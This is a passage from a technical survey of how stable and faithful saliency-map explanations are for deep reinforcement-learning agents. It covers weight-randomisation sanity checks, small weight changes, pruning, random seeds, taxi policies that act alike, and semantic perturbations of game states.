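The attacks aim to disrupt behaviour, so most of the changed maps seem to belong in the bottom right cell of the two-by-two table, where the explanation changes with the behaviour, as it should. Covering a patch of an attacked frame also removes the perturbation inside it. If that perturbation changed the action, a faithful map should highlight the patch, even when it contains only background.

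The placement is uncertain because the saliency results don't include how much the action changed in that frame. For example, an attack that makes actions more random could leave the mean action unchanged, and the maps measure only the mean. The map would then belong in the top or bottom row depending on whether the extra randomness counts as a change in behaviour. The benchmark already computes the divergence between an agent's action probabilities before and after an attack. The missing test is a search that limits this divergence while maximising the change in the saliency map.

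## Randomising the network's weights

The tests so far keep the network fixed and change the state slightly, and a good explanation should hardly change. The parameter randomisation test instead keeps the state fixed and replaces the agent's trained weights with random numbers. This destroys the agent's policy, so an explanation that stays the same fails the test.

### How the test works

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* introduced the test in 2018 for image classifiers. For an agent, it has five steps:

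1. Explain the action $a$ that the trained agent takes in state $s$.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers.
3. Explain the same action in the same state again, using the altered network.
4. Measure how similar the two explanations are.
5. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.

If $\theta_k$ stands for the weights after the top $k$ layers have become random, the result is a curve

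$$c(k)=\text{sim}\bigl(e(s,a,\theta_k),\,e(s,a,\theta)\bigr),\qquad k=1,2,\dots$$

which should fall to roughly the level of two unrelated maps. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others trained, to find out which layers a map depends on. In a companion test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained the classifier again. An agent has no labels to shuffle, so that test doesn't carry over directly.

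On classifiers, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the weights were randomised, so both methods passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU on the backward pass, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using a network.

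Integrated gradients had a mixed result. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomised. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high for the absolute values of the attributions but dropped to about zero for the signed values. The outline remains because the formula for integrated gradients multiplies the gradient by $(s_i-\bar s_i)$, which depends on the input and not on the weights. With a black baseline, this factor is zero across the black background of a Pong frame, so the maps from the original and randomised networks can both highlight only the ball, the paddles and the score.

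Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect of multiplying by the input by comparing maps with and without this factor. On an image classifier, the maps without it looked like noise once three layers had been randomised, and their structural similarity to the original was just under half that of the maps with it. On a text classifier, both kinds of map changed almost completely. They recommend comparing explanations with and without the factor. An Atari frame is much closer to the image case, but the problem can also affect agents whose state is a short list of numbers. A feature with a much larger value than the rest will tend to get a large attribution whatever the weights.

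### The test on four Atari agents

Huber and colleagues ran the test on agents in a 2021 preprint and expanded it into a journal article in 2022. They trained one DQN on each of four games, choosing two that DQNs play very well (Breakout and Space Invaders) and two that they play badly (Pac-Man and Frostbite). Each agent's input was the last four frames, shrunk to 84 × 84 greyscale pixels.

They tested five methods that perturb the frame: occlusion, RISE, LIME, SARFA and the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, which they call Noise Sensitivity. As far as they knew, nobody had run the test on perturbation-based maps before, for any kind of model. They used 1,000 states from each game and randomised the layers from the output back towards the input.

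They compared the maps by rank correlation, SSIM and the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOGs), which record the direction of edges in each small block of an image. To see what a low score looks like, they also compared 100 pairs of randomly generated maps. The average similarity of these pairs was between 0.009 and 0.037, depending on the measure and how they drew the random numbers.

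A random output layer can reverse the signs in a map. If covering the ball lowers the trained network's score for "up", it may raise the random network's score by a similar amount. The two maps then highlight the same regions with opposite signs, but a rank correlation of −1 would rate them as completely different. Huber and colleagues therefore compared the original map with both each new map and its negative, and kept the higher similarity score. For rank correlation, this is the same as taking the absolute value. This method accounts for a map whose signs all flip, but not for one whose signs flip only at some pixels, as happened with integrated gradients on classifiers.

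Most of the methods depended on the weights about as strongly as the best gradient methods in the earlier work on classifiers, with two exceptions. One was LIME, whose maps kept a very high HOG correlation, although the other two measures fell as they should. Huber and colleagues attributed this to LIME dividing the frame into the same patches whichever network it explains, so that the borders between patches show up as edges in every map.

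The blur method had the more serious problem, because its maps depended too little on the weights of the output layer. That layer turns what the network has detected into a score for each action, so it influences the agent's choice most directly.

To find the cause, Huber and colleagues built two variants of the method. One covered each region with a black circle instead of blurring it, which made little difference. The other kept the blur but switched to occlusion's formula, which uses only the score of the action being explained. This change made the maps depend far more on the weights. They didn't combine the two changes because that would have produced occlusion with circles instead of squares.

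The 99 per cent confidence bands around the averages are so narrow that they are hard to see on the graphs, but they cover only the variation between states. Each game has only one agent, so the bands can't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

### Why the blur method's maps stayed similar

Huber and colleagues think that the original formula picks up a general disturbance across all the outputs. Some algebra supports this. Let $\Delta h$ be the change that blurring a region causes in the last hidden layer, and $W$ the weights of a linear output layer with one row $w_a$ for each of $n$ actions. The Q-values then change by $W\Delta h$. If the entries of $W$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$,

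$$S=\tfrac12\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[S]=\tfrac12\,n\sigma^2\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$$

Under random output weights, a region's score is thus proportional, on average, to how strongly blurring the region disturbs the hidden layer. The regions where blurring disturbs it most also tend to rank highly under trained weights, so the two maps look alike. The change in one action's score, $w_a\cdot\Delta h$, averages zero for every region, so it produces no such pattern.

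Suppose a network has two hidden units and two actions. The trained weights are (1, −1) for "up" and (−1, 1) for "down", and the random ones are (0.3, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.4).

| Region | $\Delta h$ | Blur score, trained | Blur score, random | Change in "up", trained | Change in "up", random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | (2, 0) | 4 | 1.16 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Paddle | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.40 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Background | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

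The blur scores are highest for the ball, then the paddle, then the background, whether the weights are trained or random. The scores for "up" are highest for the ball in the trained network and for the paddle in the random one.

Huber and colleagues call their result the first computational evidence for an objection by Puri and colleagues, who had criticised the blur method for taking all the actions into account. The evidence is good, but the new formula differs from the old one in two ways. It considers one action instead of all of them, and it keeps the sign of the change instead of squaring it. Signs determined the result for integrated gradients, so they may have contributed here too. A third variant that squares the change in a single Q-value would separate the two effects.

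The algebra applies to any linear output layer, so the actor-critic agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied probably have the same problem. Their saliency maps may show what the last hidden layer responds to more than what made the agent choose one move over another.

Huber and colleagues tested faithfulness separately by uncovering a hidden frame step by step. No method did well on every version of this test, but occlusion was best at finding what mattered for the value of the state, and SARFA was best at finding what mattered for the choice of action.

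### When a good map also stays the same

A saliency map can change little when the network's weights are randomised because the image contains only one thing worth highlighting. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) gives the example of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on an empty background. A trained network should respond to the digit, and a random network may too. If their maps look alike, the explanation method isn't necessarily at fault.

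They describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the researcher uses for the test, so a comparison on one task can't isolate the effect of the weights. Their remedy is to consider several tasks $t$ that could involve the same picture $x$:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\bigl(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\bigr)\,\Pr(t\mid x)$$

Here $S$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. A method's maps are independent of the weights only if they match those of the random network on every task.

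Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which the correct map is known. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the addition, each to 99 per cent accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, and neither map looked like that of a random network. In another task, each picture consisted of two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The trained network's map covered the relevant photograph, while the random network's map covered both. Guided backpropagation, the method best known for failing the original test, therefore passed in both tasks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

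Atari games resemble MNIST in this respect. Pong has a ball, two paddles and a score on a plain background, so a random network has little else to respond to. A high similarity score in such a game is therefore ambiguous. But this confounding can't explain why the two versions of the blur method differed, because Huber and colleagues ran both on the same games with the same agents.

### Noise and surviving structure

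Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomisation test ranks explanation methods differently from tests of faithfulness. To measure faithfulness, they blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and recorded how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. On three image networks, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score backwards from layer to layer, clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, which do better on the randomisation test.

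Noise does well in the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with given average brightness and no negative covariance, the expected SSIM is lowest when the two maps are uncorrelated. Judging by the random maps that Huber and colleagues used to calibrate their measures, a method that returned fresh random numbers each time would score about 0.01 to 0.04 and pass easily. Gradients of ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which also helps them pass.

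Randomisation can also make the network less smooth. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomised their image classifier, the max-sensitivity of integrated gradients rose from 0.29 to as much as 0.45. Part of the change in an attribution map may therefore come from the extra noise in the random network's gradients.

The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. Binder and colleagues write the network as $f(x)=g(\varphi(x))$, where $\varphi$ is the untouched part and $g$ the randomised part. If $\varphi$ doesn't depend on a pixel, neither does $f$, whatever $g$ is. A faithful map therefore gives that pixel a score of zero before and after randomisation, and a map whose score there changes is less faithful.

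Strong signals also tend to stay strong when they pass through random weights. Suppose one group of hidden units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights connect both groups to a unit in the next layer. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, Binder and colleagues' formula gives the weak group at most a 3 per cent chance of exceeding it. With 25 times as many weak units, the chance is still at most 15 per cent. In a game, the units that respond to a moving ball could therefore still dominate the map when the upper layers are random.

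Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activity past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its scores for 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. The explanation hardly changed, which was appropriate because the output hadn't changed much either.

A researcher can check whether randomising the weights changed an agent's outputs by running the altered network on the same states. With four actions, a network with a random output layer will pick the original action about a quarter of the time by chance. If it picks that action far more often, or if its Q-values still follow the original ones, a similar saliency map is not clear evidence of a fault in the explanation method. Reporting the change in the Q-values next to the change in the map would make the results much easier to interpret.

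Binder and colleagues accept the basic idea that randomising the weights should affect the explanation. They advise using the similarity score only to decide whether there is any effect, not to rank methods. This fits how it was used by Huber and colleagues, who tuned their methods' settings on faithfulness because they regarded the randomisation test as a way to identify methods that don't work at all.

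*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test in this limited way on VGG16, an image classifier. It reports that after the last three feed-forward layers were randomised, maps from the SplitLRP method had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Surviving structure in the lower layers could account for a fairly high score, but it less easily explains a score of about 1.00, which gives no sign that the randomised layers affected the ranking of pixels at all.

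### Repairs

The simplest fix to the test is to use signed attributions. Binder and colleagues report that when Sundararajan and Taly reran the test this way in 2018, integrated gradients passed. Using signs makes sense for methods where they have a meaning, such as whether a pixel counts for or against moving up. It makes no difference for the blur method, whose scores are never negative.

Binder and colleagues suggest several further changes:

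- Compare the maps only at pixels to which the untouched layers respond. A researcher can find these by explaining the activity of an intermediate layer instead of the output.
- Remove the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections, and check whether the rest changes.
- Randomise from the input upwards, which destroys the strong signals first.

The first two need adapting to each network, so the test would lose the simplicity that made it popular. The third has a drawback for agents, because if the lower layers are already random, the map will have changed before the output layer is randomised, and the blur method's fault would probably have gone unnoticed. Randomising the output layer alone is still the most direct check on whether a map reflects the choice of action.

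Another approach is to compare two trained agents that learned different things from the same pictures, as Yona and Greenfeld did with classifiers. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with Pong in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, though they were studying how agents learn, not testing explanation methods. They added a second ball to the game. Hitting it with the paddle earned the agent a reward in one version and nothing in the other, but the screens looked the same.

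They trained 50 agents on each version and used LRP to compute how much saliency fell on each object, averaged over a fixed set of frames. Agents from the first version had most saliency on the original ball, and agents from the second had more on the new one. The separation between the two groups was 0.97 on a scale from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (completely separate). Three other saliency methods gave the same pattern.

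Beylier and colleagues also checked whether the agents' behaviour matched the saliency. They gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which the agent could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly went for the ball with more saliency, even after the researchers swapped the colours. Agents from the first version still sometimes chased the worthless ball, which matches the saliency that remained on it.

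This comparison avoids two of the objections to random weights. Both networks are working agents that people would want explained, and there is separate evidence that their behaviour differs. But it is much less precise, because totals per object can stay the same while the map changes within an object. It also requires training dozens of agents, which takes far more compute than overwriting a layer.

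Beylier and colleagues also computed the saliency totals at intervals during training, always on the same frames, so any change had to come from the weights. In Breakout, saliency moved from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and the paddle before the agents' scores improved noticeably. A researcher who tracked only the agents' scores would have seen the explanation change for no apparent reason, although the agents' individual moves may already have been changing.

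### What a pass means for an agent

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. "Necessary" is a little too strong, because a faithful map may stay similar after randomisation if the network's output does too. The tests are clearly not sufficient for agents, since a pass shows only that the weights affect the map in some way. That rules out an edge detector but not random noise.

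Passing the randomisation test also doesn't show that a map explains the choice of action. Occlusion passed on all the measures that Huber and colleagues used, yet its maps regularly marked the on-screen score in Pac-Man, which an agent doesn't need to choose its next move. In the faithfulness test on Space Invaders with random noise, random maps scored 0.89 for the advantage of the chosen action, while occlusion scored 0.76 and SARFA 0.79. The scores varied too much between states for these gaps to mean much, but two methods that had passed the randomisation test did no better than random maps.

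A failure at the output layer is more informative, provided that the Q-values have changed and a similar method passes on the same states. The blur method's failure met the second condition, and it is the most useful result the test has produced for agents. The test compares a trained agent only with one whose policy is partly or wholly destroyed, so it does not show what happens to explanations when the weights change slightly and the agent plays as before.

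## Small weight changes and policies that act alike

Developers often change an agent's weights without wanting to change how it acts. They might round the weights to fit the network on a smaller chip, or delete connections that contribute little. If the agent's actions stay the same, its explanations should too, whereas they should change after the weights are fully randomised. Researchers have rarely tested this on agents. Apart from one study of simulated taxi drivers, most of the evidence comes from classifiers.

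### Equal outputs and equal actions

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* for implementation invariance, which requires identical attributions for functionally equivalent networks, meaning networks with equal outputs for every input. They reason that an attribution assigns credit for the output to the input features, a task that makes no reference to how the network computes the output. Training can also reach different sets of weights that represent the same function, depending on the random starting point.

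Plain gradients and integrated gradients meet the requirement because they depend only on the function. DeepLIFT and LRP don't. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with two small networks:

$$f=\text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr),\qquad g=\text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

The outputs of $f$ and $g$ are always equal. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are:

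| Method | Network $f$ | Network $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity at the input with its activity at the baseline. In $g$, the sum inside the outer ReLU and the output both rise from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT gives the features their full contributions of 2 and −1. In $f$, the sum rises from −1 to 1 but the output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions of 3 and −1. DeepSHAP, which had the lowest RIS in half the environments of XRL-Bench, builds on DeepLIFT, so two agents with identical Q-values could get different DeepSHAP explanations.

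Implementation invariance applies to few real pairs of agents, since even rounding the weights shifts the Q-values a little. Usually a researcher knows only that two agents take the same actions, and can infer very little about their gradients from that. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that for any two-class classifier there is another that gives every input the same label but has almost arbitrary gradients, except close to the boundary between the classes.

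For example, suppose an agent pushes a cart right when $s_1$ is positive and left when it is negative, and its margin for "right" over "left" is simply $s_1$. A second agent has the margin

$$m(s)=2t+|t|\sin s_2$$

where $t$ is $100s_1$, cut off at −1 and 1. Its margin always has the same sign as $s_1$, so the two agents push the same way in every state. But wherever $s_1$ is more than 0.01 from zero, the first agent's gradient is (1, 0) and the second's is $(0,\cos s_2)$. The gradient map of the second agent marks only the feature that never affects its choice. Explaining the margin removes an offset shared by all the Q-values, but it doesn't help here.

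Integrated gradients can do better if the baseline lies on the other side of the boundary. With the baseline (−1, 0) and the state (1, 1), the attributions are (2, 0) for the first agent and about (4.0, 0.8) for the second, so feature 1 ranks first for both. With a baseline on the same side, such as (0.5, 0), feature 1 gets zero attribution for the second agent.

Kindermans and colleagues write that networks with different weights will have different gradient maps, even if they make identical predictions for every input. This can happen if "predictions" means labels, as with the cart, but not if it means the outputs themselves.

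### Shifting and rescaling the input

A network can also keep its outputs when the numbers that represent the input change, provided that its first layer changes to match. In the input-shift test, Kindermans and colleagues add a constant $m$ to every input and change the bias of each first-layer unit from $b$ to $b-w\cdot m$. The unit then computes

$$w\cdot(x+m)+b-w\cdot m=w\cdot x+b$$

which is what it computed before. Take the network $f(x)=2x$ at $x=1$. Shifting the input by 3 and setting the bias to −6 leaves the output at $2\times4-6=2$, but some attributions change:

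| Method | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline stays at 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline moves from 0 to 3 | 2 | 2 |

Integrated gradients correctly gives 8, but the zero baseline now represents a different original input. After the shift, an input of zero stands for what used to be −3. The new network outputs −6 at zero, so the method has to divide up a difference of $2-(-6)=8$.

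Kindermans and colleagues compared two classifiers of handwritten digits, one given pixels from 0 to 1 and the other given the same images shifted to run from −1 to 0. Both were 98.3 per cent accurate. The saliency maps from plain gradients and guided backpropagation stayed the same, while those from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline changed. With a black baseline, the integrated gradients maps also stayed the same, because the researchers defined black as the lowest pixel value in the data, which moved with the shift.

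That protection failed when they added a pattern instead of a single number. They added a faint drawing of a cat to every digit and adjusted the biases to cancel it, and a cat appeared in the maps from integrated gradients with either baseline. A uniform black image can't match a shift that varies from pixel to pixel. Algebraically, the attributions would not have changed if the researchers had also added the cat to the baseline.

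Plain gradients pass the shift test but fail when the units of a feature change. Suppose a Q-value is twice the agent's position in metres plus its speed, so the gradient is (2, 1). If position is given in centimetres and its weight drops to 0.02, the Q-value is the same but the gradient is (0.02, 1), which ranks speed above position. Gradient times input doesn't change, because the larger input cancels the smaller weight. Shifts and rescaling both matter for agents because programmers often subtract an average from each state feature and divide by its standard deviation before passing it to the network. Neither affects integrated gradients if the baseline is converted the same way as the state.

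### Noise, further training and rounding

Adding random noise to the weights is the easiest small change to control. In *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Such, Madhavan and colleagues added increasingly strong Gaussian noise to agents trained with seven algorithms and recorded how far their game scores fell, averaged over 13 games and three training runs. Agents from two policy-gradient methods, which train the policy's action probabilities directly, kept their scores best, although Such and colleagues saw no indisputable trend. They had expected agents from evolutionary algorithms to do best, because those algorithms work by perturbing weights.

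This procedure measured scores, not explanations. To use it for explanations, a researcher would have to compare individual actions as well, since two agents can reach the same score with different moves. The researcher should also add noise to the later layers, which influence the choice of action most directly. Such and colleagues changed only the convolutional weights because this part of the network was the same for every algorithm.

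Further training changes the weights less randomly. The Atari Model Zoo has saved copies of many agents after one, two, four, six and ten hours of training, so a researcher can look for two copies that play alike and compare their saliency maps. In Beylier and colleagues' Breakout agents, saliency moved between objects before the scores improved noticeably, which suggests that copies with equal scores may well have different maps.

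Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. With eight bits for weights between −1 and 1, rounding changes a weight by at most about 0.004, so most actions chosen by a comfortable margin should stay the same. If the network also rounds the activity of its units, its output becomes a step function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gradient maps then have to be computed on an unrounded substitute, while occlusion still works on the network itself. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) compares LIME and Grad-CAM maps of quantised classifiers. It describes an earlier study in which the highlighted regions fitted more tightly around objects after quantisation, so a change in the map is not always a deterioration.

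### Pruned and distilled networks

Pruning deletes weights or whole channels from a network, and distillation trains a new, smaller network to imitate the outputs of the old one. Park, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, did both to an image classifier and made Grad-CAM maps of the results. They counted how often the hottest point of the map fell inside the outline of the object, using only pictures that the network classified correctly:

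| Network | Parameters (millions) | Hottest point on the object |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.22 | 80.2% |
| Whole channels pruned | 3.27 | 75.3% |
| Single weights pruned | 0.53 | 75.4% |
| Distilled | 0.29 | 67.3% |

Park and colleagues suggest that a compressed network lacks the capacity for its old decision procedure and relies on shortcuts instead. Their own results count against this as a full explanation, because the figure rose to 79.1 per cent, with the same 0.29 million parameters, when they also trained the distilled network to match the original's maps. The small network could produce a similar map, but ordinary distillation did not train it to. The measure also tests stability only indirectly, because the hottest point can move from a dog's head to its tail and still count as a hit.

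*Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) prunes trained DQNs and checks whether they still meet safety requirements. In a taxi game, removing about 42 per cent of the neurons in the first layer slightly raised the probability of finishing two jobs. Because the probability changed, the pruned agent must have acted differently in some states, so its explanations should not all stay the same.

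### A new random seed

Retraining an agent from a new random seed replaces every weight. The new agent seldom turns out the same as the old one, because each collects its own experience. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that small changes in the starting weights or the order of the data can lead to policies with very different performance.

Classifiers trained on fixed data are easier to compare. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that gradient explanations differ between seeds. Black and colleagues later measured the effect by training 500 networks on each of several tabular datasets. On German Credit, a small dataset about credit risk, two networks shared on average 27 per cent of their five most important features for the same person. When a single network explained its predictions for two people picked at random, the overlap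 was 20 per cent, so two networks' explanations for the same person were only slightly more alike than one network's explanations for different people. On Adult, a larger dataset about income, the figures were 83 and 46 per cent.

These averages seem to include cases where the networks gave different labels. For 57 per cent of the people in German Credit, at least two of the 24 networks in a comparison disagreed on the label, so some of the maps would be expected to differ.

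Disagreement over labels matters less in the digit experiments of Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*. Their convolutional networks were 98 to 99 per cent accurate, so two of them could give different labels to at most about 4 per cent of the images. To compare the networks' Shapley explanations, Watson and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell which of the two networks an explanation came from. If it is right with a frequency of $M$, they define the consistency of the pair as

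$$C=1-2\,|M-0.5|$$

which is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. For networks with different seeds it was right about 97 to 98 per cent of the time, which makes the consistency about 5 per cent. Across their experiments, the average was 33 per cent for neural networks and 94 per cent for kernel methods such as support vector machines, whose training has a single best solution.

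A low score on this measure shows that the maps differ systematically, but the differences may be small. If one network always gave a corner pixel an attribution of 0.001 and the other always gave it zero, the consistency would be 0 even if the maps were otherwise identical.

Some differences between seeds have no effect on behaviour. If a feature is zero in every training state, ordinary gradient descent never changes the first-layer weights attached to it. These weights keep their random starting values, so the gradient with respect to that feature differs from seed to seed, even though the feature played no part in what the agent learned.

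### A protocol for agents

A test of small weight changes on an agent can have five steps:

1. Choose a set of states $D$ from games played by the original agent and by the altered one, and state how many there are and where they came from.
2. Change the weights, and record the kind and size of the change.
3. Run both networks on every state and compute the share in which they take the same action.
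4. In the states where they agree, explain that action with both networks and compute the average similarity of the explanations.
5. Repeat with smaller and larger changes, and report both figures each time.

With $D_=$ as the states in which the actions agree, the two figures are

$$A=\frac{|D_=|}{|D|},\qquad E=\frac{1}{|D_=|}\sum_{s\in D_=}\text{sim}\bigl(e(s,a,\theta),\,e(s,a,\theta')\bigr)$$

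An explanation similarity $E$ of 0.6 suggests an unstable explanation if the action agreement $A$ is 99.9 per cent. If $A$ is 70 per cent, the policy itself has changed substantially, and maps may reasonably differ even in states where the two agents choose the same move.

Agreement on a sample doesn't prove that the policies are identical. If two agents agree on all 1,000 independently drawn states, their true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 0.3 per cent (the upper 95 per cent confidence limit), or about three moves in a game of 1,000 steps. Neighbouring frames of a game aren't independent.

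Interpreting the similarity $E$ also requires reference values. One is the similarity between two explanations of the unchanged network made with different random draws. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) made this comparison for classifiers of online course data, using five seeds for the model and five for the explainer. The importance scores changed a lot with the model's seed and much less with the explainer's. A second, lower reference value comes from comparing maps of two unrelated states in the same network, as Black and colleagues did.

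### Taxi policies that act alike

The Rashomon effect occurs when models make the same predictions while relying on different features. The name comes from an Akira Kurosawa film that shows one crime from four perspectives (*Can we Agree?*, 2023). Gross, Betten and Spieker looked for the effect in agents that drive a simulated taxi (*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, 2025). They verified identical behaviour exactly instead of estimating it from a sample.

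The taxi has to pick up passengers and deliver them before it runs out of fuel. Its state consists of ten numbers, including its position, the fuel level, the passenger's location and destination, and the number of jobs done. Gross and colleagues used a program called a model checker to compute an optimal policy for completing five jobs. They then trained 100 neural networks to imitate this policy rather than learn from rewards. All the networks were trained on the same data, but each used a different seed.

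For each network, they started from the first state, looked up the action the network chose, added every state that action could lead to, and repeated this for each new state until there were no more to add. The result is a Markov chain containing every state the taxi can reach and the probabilities of moving between them. Two policies with the same chain behave identically in the task. The 100 networks fell into ten groups by behaviour. The largest group contained 82 networks that always completed the five jobs, and the other 18 networks failed at least some of the time.

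Gross and colleagues explained each of the 82 networks by combining its gradients over all the states in the training data and ranking the ten features. They list nine groups of networks with identical rankings, 21 networks in all. If the list is complete, the other 61 each had a unique ranking, so there were 70 different rankings for the same behaviour.

The listed rankings are more alike than one would expect from this number. For all 21 networks, the "done" flag ranks first, followed by fuel and the two position coordinates in some order, then whether a passenger is on board. The two least similar rankings have a rank correlation of about 0.85. Gross and colleagues count any difference in order as a different ranking. They don't report the size of the attributions, so some of the swaps may be between features that were nearly tied. It is odd that "done" ranks first, since the flag presumably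 marks the end of the task, when the taxi has nothing left to decide.

The behaviour check also covers only the states that the taxi can reach, while the gradients come from all the states in the environment. In a later comparison, the combined actions of five of the networks could reach 6,209 of the 72,064 states. Some of the differences in ranking may therefore come from states that the taxi never visits, where the policies may not agree. Recomputing the rankings on the reachable states alone would settle this.

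Gross and colleagues then gave those five networks more jobs than they had trained for. The table shows the probability of completing them all:

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.0 |

Policies that were indistinguishable at five jobs differed widely at seven, so the networks had learned different functions. Gross and colleagues leave to future work whether the feature rankings reflect those differences. If the policy numbers refer to the same networks throughout the paper, the rankings of policies 4 and 5 differ only in the order of the two position coordinates, yet policy 5 completed seven jobs with a probability of 0.94 and policy 4 with a probability of 0.176.

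### Error or true report

When two agents act alike but their explanations differ, both explanations may be correct. Black and colleagues take such differences as a sign that the models reach the same prediction by different processes. Watson and colleagues also attribute the problem to the networks, because explanations of kernel methods stayed consistent under the same changes to training. The taxi results support this view of the networks, because the policies began to act differently as soon as the task changed. An explanation method that gave all five policies the same map would have hidden a difference that matters when choosing among them.

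The case for calling the difference an error is strongest when the networks are functionally equivalent. No input could make $f$ and $g$ behave differently, so DeepLIFT's two attributions can't both describe how much the output depends on $x_1$. The attributions arguably reflect a real difference in structure, since $g$ subtracts 1 before the first ReLU and $f$ subtracts it afterwards. That difference may interest an engineer who wants to edit the network, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know what the agent responds to. The second cart agent is a harder case because its gradient correctly gives the slope of the margin, but that slope never affects a push.

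Park and colleagues call the changed maps of compressed networks distortions that lead to incorrect interpretations, but they also say that the maps reflect shortcuts the smaller network has adopted. If the network does use those shortcuts, the maps are right and the compression is at fault. People can also change explanations deliberately, by training a model to give misleading ones while behaving as before.

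Gross and colleagues conclude that several explanations of such policies can be equally valid for the same behaviour. This conclusion seems too generous, because researchers can test many of the differences between explanations. If fuel ranks second for one taxi policy and third for another, a researcher can change the fuel level in states the taxi can reach and count how often each policy changes its action. Equal counts would suggest that the difference in rank doesn't reflect a difference in how the policies choose actions.

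## Changing the game state in meaningful ways

Blurring the ball in a Pong frame creates an image that never occurs in the game. The agent has never trained on such images, so its response may have little to do with how it plays. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, therefore changed the game itself. They moved bricks, altered the displayed score and shifted enemies, then checked whether the saliency maps and the agent's play changed as each explanation implied. This kind of test can catch an explanation that is stable under noise but still wrong.

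### Frames outside the game's range

*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) describes an Atari console with 128 bytes (1,024 bits) of working memory. Little else that changes during play affects the picture. An 80 × 80 greyscale frame with 256 levels of brightness takes 51,200 bits to describe, so the game can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible frames. Adding random noise to a frame almost certainly creates one that the game could not produce.

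Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept in the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | same | same | Adding noise |
| Semantics-preserving | change | changes | same | Mirroring the wall of bricks in Breakout |
| Fat-hand | change | changes | changes | Teleporting the player |

The same edit to the game state can preserve the meaning relevant to one claim but be fat-hand (changing more than intended) for another. For example, moving a gap in the bricks keeps the gap but also changes its distance from the ball.

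Some methods reduce the problem without editing the game. For image classifiers, *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) estimates how likely each altered picture is to belong to the original data, and gives unlikely pictures less weight in the saliency map. This helps only if some of the altered pictures are realistic. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) builds saliency maps from changes a player would recognise, such as removing a tank, turning a friend into an enemy or altering an object's health by 30 per cent. These changes affect the agent's input, not a running game, so they can't show how play would have continued.

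### From a heat map to a testable claim

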